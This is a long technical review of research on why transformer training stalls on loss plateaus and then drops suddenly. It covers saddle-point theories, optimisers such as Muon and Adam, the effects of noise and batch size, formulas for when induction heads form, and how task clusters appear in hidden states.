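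Attention then concentrates on the most common symbol (the "focus" of the title). As the embeddings adjust, the other symbols attend less to it (the "dilution"). The model next has to tell the rarer symbols apart. If they are all equally common, the linear equations contain no direction that separates them, and the model is stuck. A small difference δ in their frequencies creates such a direction, with a growth rate proportional to δ. This last result covers only three symbols, but it suggests that a plateau can be long because the things the model has to separate barely differ in the data.

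Chen and colleagues also trained their one-layer model on ordinary English text from WikiText and TinyStories. Attention first moved to frequent tokens such as "the" and spaces, and later away from them. This matches the predicted order but doesn't show that the weights were near a saddle at any stage.

### An optimiser that avoids the saddles

If a small gradient causes the plateau, an optimiser that ignores the gradient's size should remove it. Muon, an optimiser used to train large language models such as DeepSeek-V4, nearly ignores that size. A gradient matrix is a sum of separate directions, each with a strength called a singular value. Muon sets all the non-zero singular values to approximately 1, so the weights move about as fast along weak directions as along strong ones.

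*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) analyses spectral gradient descent, an idealised version of Muon that sets the strengths to exactly 1 and has no momentum. With this method, a single weight moves downhill at constant speed. In the two-weight example, a and b each grow by 1 per unit of time. Starting from 0.001, their product reaches 0.1 after 0.32 units and 0.9 after another 0.63. The wait is now shorter than the drop, and starting closer to zero barely lengthens it.

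They prove that the same happens in the linear attention model of Zhang and colleagues. Spectral gradient descent doesn't pass near the saddles, and all the heads grow at the same speed from the start. The time to learn a direction with variance λ is proportional to λ^(−1/3), compared with 1/λ² under gradient descent. With variances of 0.4 and 0.1, the slower direction takes about 1.6 times as long as the faster one, instead of 16 times.

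The proof assumes that the heads start aligned with the directions along which the inputs vary. Under ordinary gradient descent, small weights align this way on their own early in training, but under the spectral method they don't, so the assumption is stronger for that method. The proof also applies the method to a reduced set of weights. In simulations with the full weight matrices, the heads still grew together.

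Bypassing the saddles may have a drawback. Dragutinović and colleagues trained a two-layer softmax transformer on sequences that count around a circle of eight numbers with a fixed skip. With a skip of 3, for example, a sequence might begin 1, 4, 7, 2, 5. The skip varies between sequences, so the model has to infer it from the context. They used skips of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3 for training and a skip of −2 for testing.

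The model trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) predicted the new skip nearly as well as a skip of 2, whereas the model trained with Muon predicted it poorly. The SGD model relied mostly on one head, while the Muon model used both heads more equally. Dragutinović and colleagues suggest that learning one component at a time makes a model more likely to reuse it for related tasks, and that the Muon model learned the skips more separately. Changing the order of the training data did not help the Muon model, but making it learn the weights in a set order did, which supports their explanation. The evidence is limited to one small task with one missing skip, and it concerns what the models learned, not whether either was near a saddle point.

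### Larger weights and noisy gradients

Most of these theories assume very small starting weights. In the linear attention model, Zhang and colleagues found that larger starting weights shortened every plateau. With the largest, the loss began to fall at once and followed a smooth exponential curve. They note that weights in practice usually start between these extremes, and that the loss curve then mixes the plateaus and sudden drops with the smooth exponential shape.

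Transformers can nevertheless have long plateaus without unusually small weights. It may be enough for the part of each weight vector that already points in a useful direction to be small. Two random vectors with 256 entries, the width of Kim and colleagues' model, typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/16 in magnitude. If a circuit needs three such vectors to point the right way, the product of their similarities to the right directions starts at about 1/4,000, even if the vectors are of ordinary length. By this rough estimate, a wide network could start close to a saddle even if its weights are not small overall.

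Another common assumption is that each training step uses the population loss, the average over all possible data. This is fairly harmless if every batch contains new sequences, because the batch gradient is then correct on average. But the batch gradient is also noisy. At a sub-n-gram solution, the errors cancel only across many sequences, so any one batch still pushes the weights in some direction. This noise can help training escape by creating the small differences from which growth starts.

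Noise may also explain why plateaus persist with Adam, the most common optimiser. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. In the two-weight example without noise, this would make both weights move at a nearly constant speed and largely remove the plateau. But the trigram model, trained with Adam, still had long plateaus. If the noise is much larger than the average gradient, Adam scales its steps to the noise, and the average gradient contributes little to each step. The waiting times for plain gradient descent therefore don't apply directly to most real training runs.

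When Yüksel and colleagues reduced the number of sequences in a fixed training set, the model went through fewer stages. With 600 sequences, it concentrated on the two most important groups of symbols and gave the third very little attention, even after it had begun to fit noise in the data. On such a small dataset, a flat loss may mean that the model has learned all it can from the data and that no drop will follow.

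Ordinary softmax transformers have thus reproduced the order of the stages and, in the n-gram task, also the losses on the plateaus. None of these experiments measured the curvature of the loss during a plateau, which would distinguish a true saddle from a nearly flat slope that the model slowly drifts down.

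## Does a plateau remain when the context names the task outright?

A model that infers its task from examples has to learn both to recognise the task and to carry it out, and difficulty with either could cause a plateau. Sahasrabudhe removed the need for recognition by adding a label to the input that specifies which answer is wanted. The loss still plateaued, so a model can stall even when it doesn't have to infer its task from examples.

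### A label for every answer

Each input pairs a string with a selector that picks one of the string's K targets. For example, the string K7Q2MX might map to P0ZD with one selector and W1CT with another. With 1,000 strings and 20 targets each, the dataset has D = 20,000 combinations, and the model has to store all of them in its weights.

This selector is a narrower label than "add 3" in the earlier four-rule example. "Add 3" specifies what to do with any digit, but a selector is useful only once the model has learned the targets of the string beside it.

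The transformer had four layers and about 600,000 parameters. Its loss reached ln K, the level of a model that ignores the selector, within a few hundred steps. It usually stayed there for thousands more steps and then fell almost to zero. Recurrent networks and networks built from MLPs also had the plateau and the drop, so attention isn't necessary for either. A two-layer network without nonlinearities was still on the plateau after 30,000 steps. It can add the effects of the string and the selector, but it can't make the effect of one depend on the other.

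### More combinations, longer wait

Giving each string more targets also enlarges the dataset. To separate the two effects, Sahasrabudhe used fewer strings when the number of targets per string, K, was larger. With 10,000 combinations, the model escaped the plateau after about 1,600 steps whether K was 5, 10, 20 or 36. With 20,000, it took about 3,950 steps, again regardless of K. The number of targets per string therefore sets the height of the plateau but not its length.

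Over ten datasets with D = 3,000 to 36,000 combinations, the escape time rose from 450 to 8,750 steps, roughly as D^1.19. Most of this rise is expected because the model sees each combination less often in a larger dataset. At 128 examples per step, it went through the smallest dataset about 19 times before escaping and the largest about 31 times. If the number of passes had been constant, the exponent would have been 1. The extra 0.19 is still unexplained, and its size is uncertain because a separate comparison of architectures gave an exponent of 1.70 for transformers.

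Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, found a similar dependence in a more natural setting. They trained language models with 44 million parameters on invented biographies, in which a person's name determines facts such as birthplace and employer. The loss on these facts plateaued at the level a model would reach by predicting answers according to their overall frequency, regardless of the person. The plateau's length was nearly proportional to the number of people.

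The plateau disappeared when Zucchet and colleagues trained a new model with attention patterns from one that had already passed it. The new model still had to store every fact, so storage does not seem to cause the plateau. The researchers argue that until attention links the answer to the name, errors in the answer produce little useful training signal for the name. No one has tried reusing attention patterns this way on the selector task.

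### Do all the strings improve together?

At several points in training, Sahasrabudhe took 200 strings and measured how many of each string's targets the model got right.

| Targets per string | Time, as share of escape time | Strings at least 80% correct | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49% | 0% | 15% |
| 10 | 97% | 31.5% | 65% |
| 10 | 151% | 99% | 97% |
| 20 | 48% | 0% | 8% |
| 20 | 73% | 0% | 19% |
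| 20 | 96% | 1.5% | 51% |
| 20 | 149% | 87% | 87% |

Sahasrabudhe concludes that a shared circuit starts to work for all strings at once. A rough calculation supports this. If the model learned each string independently, with waiting times that varied by about 30%, as they typically do between training runs, about ten of the 200 strings would have passed the 80% mark by half the escape time, but none had.

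The 80% mark makes the change look more sudden than it was. With 20 targets per string, mean accuracy rose from 8% to 51% before 2% of the strings passed that mark. Random guessing among the targets would give 5%, so the model was already slightly better than chance halfway to the escape.

### Early use of the selector

The earlier test, which shuffles the selectors within a batch, can detect this early progress. Sahasrabudhe counts the selector as in use once shuffling raises the loss by more than 0.1 nats at three successive checks. On average, this happened before the loss dropped, by about half the escape time. In one run with 20 targets per string, the test detected the selector's influence at about step 2,750, and the loss dropped at about step 8,700.

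Part of this lead comes from the choice of thresholds. With 20 targets, the loss must fall by 1.5 nats to count as an escape, which is 15 times the threshold for shuffling. Suppose the model raises the probability of the right target from 5% to 5.5% and divides the rest equally among the other targets. The loss falls from 3.00 to 2.90 nats, and shuffling raises it back to about 3.00. The shuffling test would detect this change, but the loss curve would still look flat.

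To find where the model processes the selector, Sahasrabudhe set the output of each of the 16 attention heads to zero in turn. Early in the plateau, removing any one head raised the loss by at most about 0.02 nats. In the middle of the transition, with 20 targets, removing one head in the first layer raised the loss by 1.72 nats, while removing any of the other three heads in that layer raised it by 1.03 to 1.07. Sahasrabudhe identifies the head with the 1.72-nat effect as the one that routes the selector.

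The evidence for a single routing head is weak. With 10 targets, removing the candidate head raised the loss by 1.41 nats, hardly more than the 1.27 to 1.30 from removing its neighbours. With 20 targets, removing any first-layer head after the transition raised the loss by at least 3.28 nats. A model that ignored only the selector would have a loss of 3.00, so these removals must also damage something else, perhaps how the model reads the string.

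### A shallow way down

The Hessian is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, and its eigenvalues give the curvature along particular directions. On the plateau with 20 targets, the largest eigenvalue was about 2.8 and the smallest about −0.005. The negative value means the loss curves downwards in at least one direction, so the plateau is not a local minimum, which agrees with the saddle theories. After the loss had fallen, the smallest eigenvalue was slightly positive.

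On the plateau, successive changes to the weights had a cosine similarity of 0.04, so their directions were almost unrelated. At the transition, the similarity rose to about 0.8. Sahasrabudhe interprets the plateau as a random walk that ends when training finds the shallow direction.

The curvature alone doesn't predict how long this takes. Under plain gradient descent with the same learning rate of 0.001, a small deviation along the shallow direction would need 1/(0.001 × 0.005) = 200,000 steps to grow by a factor of e. The model escaped after a few thousand steps, but it was trained with AdamW, a version of Adam, which can move much faster where gradients are small.

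### Noise and the case against a barrier

Smaller batches make the gradient noisier, and a higher learning rate increases the effect of this noise on the weights. Sahasrabudhe found that both changes delayed the escape from the plateau.

Raising the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.002 lengthened the wait from 2,100 to 7,550 steps, and at 0.005 the model did not escape the plateau. If noise had no effect, updates almost seven times as large should have shortened the wait. These were single runs, but runs with three random seeds support the trend for large datasets. With 20,000 combinations, the mean wait rose from 5,750 steps at a learning rate of 0.002 to 30,300 at 0.003. With 5,000 or 10,000 combinations, the mean wait did not rise steadily over the higher rates tested.

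The evidence from batch size is weaker:

| Examples per batch | Steps to escape | Examples processed |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 23,200 | 742,000 |
| 64 | 7,200 | 461,000 |
| 128 | 3,200 | 410,000 |
| 256 | 1,600 | 410,000 |
| 512 | 1,000 | 512,000 |

The step counts differ by a factor of 23, mostly because a small batch contains fewer examples. When measured in examples processed, the largest difference is a factor of 1.8, and only the smallest batch stands out. Each row is a single run. Where Sahasrabudhe used three seeds, the standard deviation of the escape time was between 22% and 71% of its mean.

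The direction of the learning-rate effect still matters because it is the opposite of what a barrier would produce. In a local minimum, the gradient pushes the weights back whenever they move away, so they can leave only if noise carries them over the higher loss around them. More noise should therefore shorten the plateau.

Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, demonstrate this in a small linear network with a penalty on large weights. The network reached the best solution in about ten passes through the data from a random start, but when started in a local minimum, it stayed there for about 5,500 passes. Higher learning rates shortened the wait, and the logarithm of the wait fell in proportion to one over the learning rate, as the theory of barrier crossing predicts. On the selector plateau, higher learning rates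 lengthened the wait and the curvature was negative in some directions, and both results are evidence against a barrier there.

### Does an entropic force hold the model back?

Sahasrabudhe proposes that noise actively keeps the model on the plateau through an "entropic force". Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, derive such a force from the fact that training takes steps of finite size. To a first approximation, these steps act as if they were reducing

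loss + (η/4) × average of |g|²

where η is the learning rate and g is the gradient from one batch. The second term favours weights at which batch gradients are small, and its influence grows with the learning rate. According to Sahasrabudhe, gradients are small on the plateau because the competing targets for each string cancel, so noise penalises any departure.

This remains a hypothesis, because the study did not measure the force. The argument also has a problem. The targets cancel when averaged over the whole dataset, but with 1,000 strings and 128 examples per batch, most strings in a batch appear only once. Every example's gradient is also close to zero once the model has solved the task, so the extra term is smaller at the solution than on the plateau. For the force to oppose the escape, batch gradients would have to grow before they shrink. Sahasrabudhe suggests adding random noise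 directly to the gradients, which would test the effect of noise without changing the data or the batch size.

Noise can hold training at a saddle in other ways. *Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and colleagues, 2023) studies saddles where the noise itself vanishes. Near such a point, each step multiplies a small deviation by 1 − ηh, where η is the learning rate and h is the curvature for that batch. Suppose h is −3 or 2 with equal probability. Its average is −0.5, so the average loss curves downwards. At a learning rate of 0.1, the two factors are 1.3 and 0.8. Their product is 1.04, so the deviation tends to grow and training escapes. At 0.2, the factors are 1.6 and 0.6. Their product is 0.96, so the deviation tends to shrink and training stays at the saddle.

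*Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) similarly shows that noise can draw training towards saddles where parts of the network are redundant or switched off. Both results make it plausible that noise delays escape, but they concern plain stochastic gradient descent, and no one has checked whether the selector plateau is a saddle of this kind.

### Step size against noise

A higher learning rate makes the steps both larger and noisier, and the two effects can oppose each other. Aquino-Michaels (2026), in *The Orthogonalized Read Is a Removable Training Scaffold for Recurrent Memory*, separated them in a small recurrent network that had to recall the value paired with a key among many distracting tokens. The network's accuracy stayed near chance for a long time and then rose sharply. The experiment covered five batch sizes and three learning rates, with eight seeds per combination.

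In a statistical fit to these runs, the rate of escape was proportional to the learning rate to the power 3.0 when noise was held constant. It was inversely proportional to noise to the power 1.65, where noise is the squared learning rate divided by the batch size. Doubling the batch size therefore tripled the rate of escape. Doubling the learning rate changed it by only about 16%, because the learning rate's direct effect and its effect through noise nearly cancelled. In a related set of runs, the middle of three learning rates worked best. The steady delay that Sahasrabudhe found may thus be one side of a U-shaped curve, and learning rates well below 0.0003 might also lengthen the wait.

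Small batches do not require the same extra training data for induction heads to form in language models. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that smaller batches delayed these heads when measured in training steps but not in tokens. By their formula, halving the batch size increases the steps needed by 29% and cuts the tokens needed by 35%.

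### Eureka-moments

An earlier study, *Eureka-Moments in Transformers* (Hoffmann, Schrodi and colleagues, 2023), attributed a similar delay to softmax attention. The researchers trained transformers on images that each contained two handwritten digits and two pictures of clothing. If the digits matched, the model had to classify the clothing at the top right, and otherwise the clothing at the bottom left. The model had to compare the digits to know which picture to classify, but the training labels gave only the final answer.

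The transformers soon learned to classify clothing but chose which picture to classify without using the digits. In seven of ten runs, they later learned to compare the digits, after an average of 207 passes through the data, and accuracy jumped. When the top-right picture was the right one 65% of the time, they first learned to always choose it. This resembles the selector plateau, where the model has learned how likely each answer is overall but doesn't use the information that decides between them.

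Hoffmann and colleagues could read both digits from the hidden states in every layer, but not whether the digits matched. Attention was mostly on the clothing, and it was low and nearly uniform over the digits. With such attention, the softmax passes only small gradients back to the query and key weights. These gradients were roughly three to ten times smaller than those for the value weights.

To test this explanation, they rescaled the attention scores to amplify small differences between them. All ten runs then succeeded, after an average of 28 passes. Equalising the gradients of the three kinds of weights also helped, but it failed in all four runs on a harder version in which the digits and clothing could swap places. A ResNet, an image network without attention, learned the original task in three passes.

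Softmax attention can therefore lengthen a plateau considerably. It can't be the only cause, because Gopalani and Hu found plateaus with linear attention, and networks without attention plateaued on the selector task.

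## What sets the length of the plateau, and can the jump be predicted?

On the selector task, the plateau lengthened with the number of combinations the model had to store. When a model must find the right positions in its context, the plateau's length also depends on how hard those positions are to find. Baherwani and colleagues varied this difficulty directly in a second synthetic task, which they used alongside their mixture of cell rules.

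In the second task, the linear map, the model receives a row of S random bits and must output another row of the same length. Each output bit is the parity of s input bits, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. With S = 16 and s = 3, for example, the fifth output bit might depend on input bits 2, 9 and 14. The input bits that each output depends on stay fixed throughout a run, so the model has no hidden task to infer.

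A one-layer transformer learned the map in a series of jumps, each corresponding to one output bit. At the jump that Baherwani and colleagues examined most closely, two heads that had spread their attention almost uniformly began to focus on the inputs that mattered for that bit. Runs with different random seeds learned the bits in different orders and at different times.

With rows of 8 bits, the model learned the map for any s, the number of inputs each output depends on. With 16 bits, it had the most trouble when s was about half the row length. With 32, it almost never learned the map within 10,000 steps unless s was 1 or 32. Medium values of s may be hard partly because they allow so many patterns. There are 16 ways to choose one input from 16, but 12,870 ways to choose eight. The number of patterns can't be the whole explanation, though, because the task with two relevant inputs out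 of 32 was harder than the one with three out of 16, even though it allows fewer patterns (496 versus 560). A longer row also gives each relevant input a smaller share of the initial attention.

Raising the attention scores of the relevant inputs removed the delay, as it did in the mixture of cell rules. With eight relevant inputs out of 16, the model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps without the change and solved the task in under 1,000 with it. Computing the parity was therefore easy once the model attended to the relevant inputs.

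### When the model also has to infer the rule

Experiments with the cell rules test task inference directly. The number of rules had no effect on the plateau, but the number of successive states in each sequence did. As Baherwani and colleagues lengthened the sequences, the plateau first became shorter and then longer. They suggest that extra states initially provide needed evidence about the rule, but beyond some point mainly make the relevant cells harder to find.

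The first part of this explanation, that the context contains too few cell changes to identify the rule, is doubtful. Two states of 64 cells give at most 64 changes, but only about a quarter of the rules agree with any one change, so a model that had stored 256 rules could usually identify the active one after about six changes. More evidence would matter if the model instead had to work out the rule's table from the context.

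The threshold may also contribute, because the average loss that has to fall below 1.3 nats includes the first state, which is random. With two states, the loss on the second state has to fall by 0.17 nats, while with 16 states, a fall of 0.09 nats on the predictable states is enough.

Having to infer the rule did affect which models could solve the task. Extra layers brought no benefit when there was a single rule, but with 64 rules one layer was not enough, and each increase in depth made learning faster and lowered the final loss. So inferring the rule seems to require more computation.

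### Repetition in the training data

*The emergence of sparse attention* derives the effect of context length in a very simple model. The input is a sequence of T random vectors with d entries each, and the correct output is a fixed linear function of the last vector. The model consists of a set of attention scores and a weight matrix. Let w measure how far the matrix has moved towards the right function, and let a be the amount by which the last vector's attention score exceeds the others. Both start at zero, and early in training they change approximately as

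dw/dt = (1 + a)/(T√d) and da/dt = w/(T√d)

At first only w grows, because better attention can't improve an output that is always zero. After that, growth in w and improvement in attention speed each other up. Both rates contain the factor 1/(T√d), so the plateau's length is proportional to T√d, apart from a logarithmic factor. Doubling the context length T roughly doubles the plateau's length, and doubling the vector dimension d makes it about 1.4 times as long.

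Repetition in the training data shortens this plateau. If the relevant vector appears B times in the context, it receives B times as much attention at the start, and the plateau is about B times shorter. This effect is separate from the repetition bias discussed earlier, which concerns the model's outputs.

Repetition across sequences also helps. Suppose the same vector is the relevant one in a fraction p of all sequences. The model learns the right output for that vector early, which gives it a reason to attend to the right position, and the improved attention speeds up learning for all other vectors. The theory divides the wait by

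√(p²d + (1 − p)²)

With 64 entries and p = 0.5, this is a factor of about 4. The plateau is shorter even on test sequences without the repeated vector.

Standard two-layer transformers showed the same trends with different exponents. Their plateau grew as T to the power 0.80 and d to the power 1.29. Replacing Adam with plain gradient descent made it much longer. In the lookup task with key-value pairs, repetition within a sequence made learning up to four times faster, and repetition across sequences up to twice as fast. But too much repetition led to poor results on new data. If the same key appears several times in a context, the model can often guess the answer without looking anything up, by choosing the most frequent value.

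### Dense and sparse grammars

The number of possible symbols can also lengthen a plateau, or create one. Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta (2026), in *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages*, trained transformers on four-token sentences from a random grammar. A root symbol produces two hidden symbols, each of which produces two tokens. The model predicts the fourth token from the first three. The third token is the most direct clue because it shares a parent with the fourth, whereas the first two are related to it only through the root.

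In a dense grammar, each symbol can produce many different pairs. The model first learned to use the third token, after a number of steps proportional to the vocabulary size V (fitted exponent 1.00 ± 0.02). The loss then stayed flat until the model learned to use the first two tokens as well, after a number of steps proportional to V³ (fitted exponent 3.04 ± 0.34). Doubling the vocabulary therefore doubles the time to the first drop and multiplies the time to the second by eight. With 48 symbols, the second drop came after roughly a thousand times as many steps as the first.

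In a sparse grammar, where each symbol produces only a handful of pairs, the loss fell in a single drop after a time roughly proportional to √V. There was no plateau, even though the first two tokens carried more information relative to the third token than they did in the dense grammar.

Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta can explain the exponents 1 and ½ with a model consisting only of a table of scores for every pair of successive tokens. In a sparse grammar, an entry receives a training signal only when its first token appears, which happens in about one sample in V. Its average gradient is therefore V times weaker, but the noise in the gradient is only √V times weaker. Because Adam scales its steps to this noise, progress slows by a factor of √V. With plain gradient descent, the predicted times are V for sparse grammars and V² for dense ones. The argument doesn't cover the V³ stage.

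Each run used one fixed grammar, so these exponents describe how long a model takes to learn a language, not how long it takes to learn to recognise which of several languages is active.

### A formula for induction heads

To predict when induction heads form in language models, Aoyama and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 50 to 350 million parameters and added six Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion. For each of the 35 models, they identified the step at which attention to the token after an earlier occurrence began to rise. A formula with just two inputs fits these steps:

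steps = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

Here B is the number of sequences per batch and C is the number of tokens per sequence. The table compares the formula with the average of three runs at each of six settings.

| Batch size | Context size | Steps by the formula | Steps observed | Tokens observed (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 | 21 |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 | 28 |
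| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 | 53 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 | 94 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 | 127 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 | 426 |

The largest error is a factor of 1.6. The models in the last row needed 20 times as many tokens as those in the first, so a fixed figure such as 2.5 billion tokens can hold only for models trained with similar settings.

Aoyama and colleagues report a correlation of 0.986 between the predicted and observed numbers of tokens. This overstates the formula's accuracy, because both numbers equal a step count multiplied by B × C. A better test is to fit the formula to 28 models and predict the other seven. In that test, the formula explained between 77% and 93% of the variation in the number of steps.

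Model size had no significant effect on when induction heads formed, but the data are compatible with them forming anywhere from 26% earlier to 33% later in a model ten times as large.

The formula predicts that induction heads form earlier when contexts are longer, but in the lookup task, putting more pairs in the context delayed learning. Aoyama and colleagues point out that a longer stretch of ordinary text contains more repeated word pairs and gives the model more tokens per step. In the lookup task, a longer context mainly adds distractors.

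### What the text has to contain

A formula for timing is useful only if the heads form, and they did not form with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer. More than 95% of passages this short contain no repeated pair of successive tokens, so learning to detect one would reduce the loss very little.

To find out how much repetition is needed, Aoyama and colleagues generated text with two controlled properties. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the sequence. Reliability is the share of these repeats that are followed by the same token as before. In "the cat saw the cat and the dog", three of the eight words are repeats, so the frequency is 0.375. Only one of the three, the second "the", is followed by the same word as before ("cat"), so the reliability is 1/3.

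Across 60 models, the approximate boundary between forming and not forming induction heads was

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

The reliability has to be about 0.37 at a frequency of 0.1 and about 0.20 at a frequency of 0.5. Reliability matters more than frequency, which makes sense because copying the previous successor is a poor strategy if that successor is usually wrong.

In ordinary text, the share of passages with repeated pairs changed how fast the heads strengthened but had no significant effect on when they started to form.

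*Mechanistic Data Attribution* also describes experiments that changed the training data. The samples that contributed most to induction heads were spread evenly over training, but the top 10% accounted for up to half of the total influence. Many of the most influential samples were highly repetitive, such as LaTeX, XML and even meaningless strings. Ignoring these samples during training delayed the heads, and duplicating them made the heads form earlier. Doing the same to randomly chosen samples had almost no effect. The make-up of the data therefore affects how soon the transition happens. The order of the data seems to matter little, which is one reason a formula that ignores order can work.

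### An earlier diagnosis

*Breaking through the Learning Plateaus of In-context Learning in Transformer* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) studies a problem that requires task inference. Each image shows an object in a room and has six properties, including the object's colour, its shape and the floor's colour. In any one sequence, the labels depend on only one of these properties. The model has to infer which one from up to 39 labelled images and then label a new image. The code that turns property values into labels is either the same in all sequences or drawn from a set of codes.

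More codes made the plateau longer. To see which part of the problem the model was slow to learn, Fu and colleagues trained small classifiers to read information from the hidden states. With random codes, training improved the model's representation of which property was active but worsened its representation of the images' property values. They concluded that the plateau lasts because the model fails to represent the image it has to label.

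All three of their remedies improve this representation. They are to begin training with a single code, to use a single code for half of the data throughout, and to add a loss that trains the model to represent all six properties. Each shortened the plateau or removed it. After 20 passes through the data, a model with 6.7 million parameters trained with the second remedy was about as accurate as a model twice its size trained only on random codes for 50 passes.

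Adding a loss term that trained the model to name the active property hardly helped. Fu and colleagues take this as further evidence that task inference is not the bottleneck. But a model must be able to read the properties before it can tell which one the labels follow, so it may not yet have been able to learn to name the active one.

These experiments seem to conflict with those on cell rules, where the number of rules did not affect the plateau. The results may differ because of what changes between tasks. Every cell rule uses the same neighbouring cells, so every sequence trains the same attention pattern. But with many label codes, the same label can stand for different property values, which makes it a poor training signal for reading images.

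### Regular averages and irregular runs

Some evidence suggests that jumps happen at a predictable point in training, while other evidence from the same set of models suggests that their timing is largely a matter of chance. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released 45 new Pythia runs in *PolyPythias*, bringing the total to ten at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. Within each size, the runs differ only in their initial weights and data order. Benchmark accuracy started to improve around step 1,000, or 2.1 billion tokens, and only two of the 50 runs were outliers.

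*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) found similar regularity in attention to the previous token, which an induction head needs. It measured the strongest previous-token head in nine runs at each of four model sizes. A single curve explained 95% of the variation across all runs and checkpoints. The rise started between steps 512 and 2,000, somewhat earlier in larger models. The heads' positions in the network varied much more than their timing.

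Baherwani and colleagues used the same Pythia runs but measured when each model first completed a particular repeated string correctly. The times varied widely, and some of the small models never did. All ten runs succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, and larger models succeeded earlier on average.

The two kinds of result come from different measurements. Trott averaged over many sentences and took the strongest head wherever it was, which hid differences between runs in the head responsible and the sentences where it worked. Such differences are visible on a single prompt. Van der Wal and colleagues found the same contrast in their benchmarks, where runs of the same size had similar accuracy but their agreement on individual answers was only about 0.5 at the end of training (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

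Even within one run, different prompts for the same copying task started to work at different times. In the 410-million-parameter models, the attention heads that mattered for two such prompts overlapped by 23% on average, compared with 5% expected by chance. Baherwani and colleagues speculate, but did not test, that one circuit does the copying and another controls when it is used. If so, the model would learn to select a task separately from learning to perform it.

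In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) show how average performance can change smoothly with model size even though chance affects whether individual runs succeed. They trained small transformers from hundreds of random seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. At many model sizes, the runs formed two clusters, one that succeeded and one that failed. The clusters remained when a continuous measure of error replaced accuracy. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, although results for a single seed could jump from one size to the next.

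The study compares models of different sizes at the end of training, but the same reasoning applies to time, because averaging over runs that jump at different steps hides the jumps. A formula can therefore predict the average time of the jump accurately but still predict poorly when a particular run will jump.

How predictable the jump is depends on the ability. For induction heads, the step at which they started to form typically varied by 2% to 16% across the three seeds at each of Aoyama and colleagues' six settings. On the selector plateau, the corresponding spread was 22% to 71%. The timing of induction heads may vary less because almost every batch of ordinary text contains many chances to use them. The formula can forecast their appearance fairly well before training begins, at least for models and data like those used to derive it. For a new mixture of tasks, researchers would first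 have to measure the exponents, because they change with the task, the architecture and the optimiser.

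## When do tasks become separate inside the network?

If a model infers its task before answering, sequences from different tasks should produce different hidden states. Han and colleagues looked for these differences during training, using the regression problem in which only four of the 16 inputs affect the output.

### Four groups of inputs

The four relevant inputs form one of four fixed groups, and their weights are new in each sequence. The model, a 12-layer transformer with 9.5 million parameters, receives up to 20 examples per sequence. Han and colleagues trained it with five random seeds.

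Finding the group cuts the number of examples needed from 16 to 4, because each example gives one linear equation in the unknown weights. The table gives the expected squared error on a new query, ignoring the small noise in the data.

| Examples seen | Group known | All 16 weights unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 |
| 8 | 0 | 2 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 |

The average error over the 20 predictions in a sequence is 0.5 when the group is known and 1.7 when it isn't. A real model has to find the group from the same examples, so its error is slightly above 0.5. Any group can fit four examples exactly with some choice of weights, so the model can't rule out the wrong groups for certain until the fifth example. If a group needs implausibly large weights to fit, that may be earlier evidence against it.

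### One cluster, then two, then four

The groups are equally difficult, but the model did not learn them together. In the main run, the error on one group dropped abruptly around epoch 10. The error on the other three fell in two smaller steps, around epochs 10 and 40.

Han and colleagues compared the hidden states at three points along these curves. At the first point, the groups shared a cluster, and the model's errors resembled those of a 16-dimensional weighted LASSO, a regression that favours solutions with few non-zero weights. At the second, one group had its own cluster and the model had begun to solve it as a four-dimensional regression. At the third, all four groups were separate and the model solved each as a four-dimensional regression. The separation was clear only from the fifth layer onwards.

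Chance seems to determine which group separates first and whether any group separates before the others. Han and colleagues show loss curves for three further runs. In two, one group again separated from the others, but in the third, the error on all four groups fell together. With six groups in 24 dimensions, one separated after about 100 epochs, another after about 200, and the remaining four around epoch 300.

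Han and colleagues made their cluster plots with UMAP, which places high-dimensional vectors on a plane while trying to keep neighbours together. These plots need careful interpretation because UMAP and the related method t-SNE can turn overlapping groups into well-separated clusters, as *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods* (Liu, Ma and Zhong, 2024) shows. When the paper applied t-SNE to points drawn from two overlapping normal distributions, the method pushed the ambiguous points to the edges of two tight clusters. Two-dimensional plots can also hide a real separation. In *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026), a linear classifier identified the task from a language model's hidden states with over 98% accuracy, although the tasks had not looked separable in a two-dimensional plot.

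Han and colleagues therefore also use a measure that does not depend on a plot, which they call task decodability. For each hidden state, they find the ten nearest other states in the full space and predict the task that is most common among them. The score is the share of correct predictions, and random guessing among four groups would give 25%. The score for the first group to separate rose as its error dropped, which supports the order seen in the plots.

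Clusters also form in other settings. Gibson and colleagues saw them appear during training in a circuit that recognises up to 128 stored Markov chains.

### Swapping one group for another

Separate clusters could be a by-product that the rest of the network doesn't use. Han and colleagues tested this with activation patching. They averaged the layer-5 hidden states over many sequences from one group, inserted the average while the model processed a sequence from the same group or a different one, and measured the change in error.

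| Source of the average | One group separate | All four separate |
|---|---|---|
| Same group | Error slightly lower or unchanged | Error clearly lower |
| Different group, same cluster | Error slightly lower or unchanged | (no shared clusters) |
| Different cluster | Error much higher | Error much higher |

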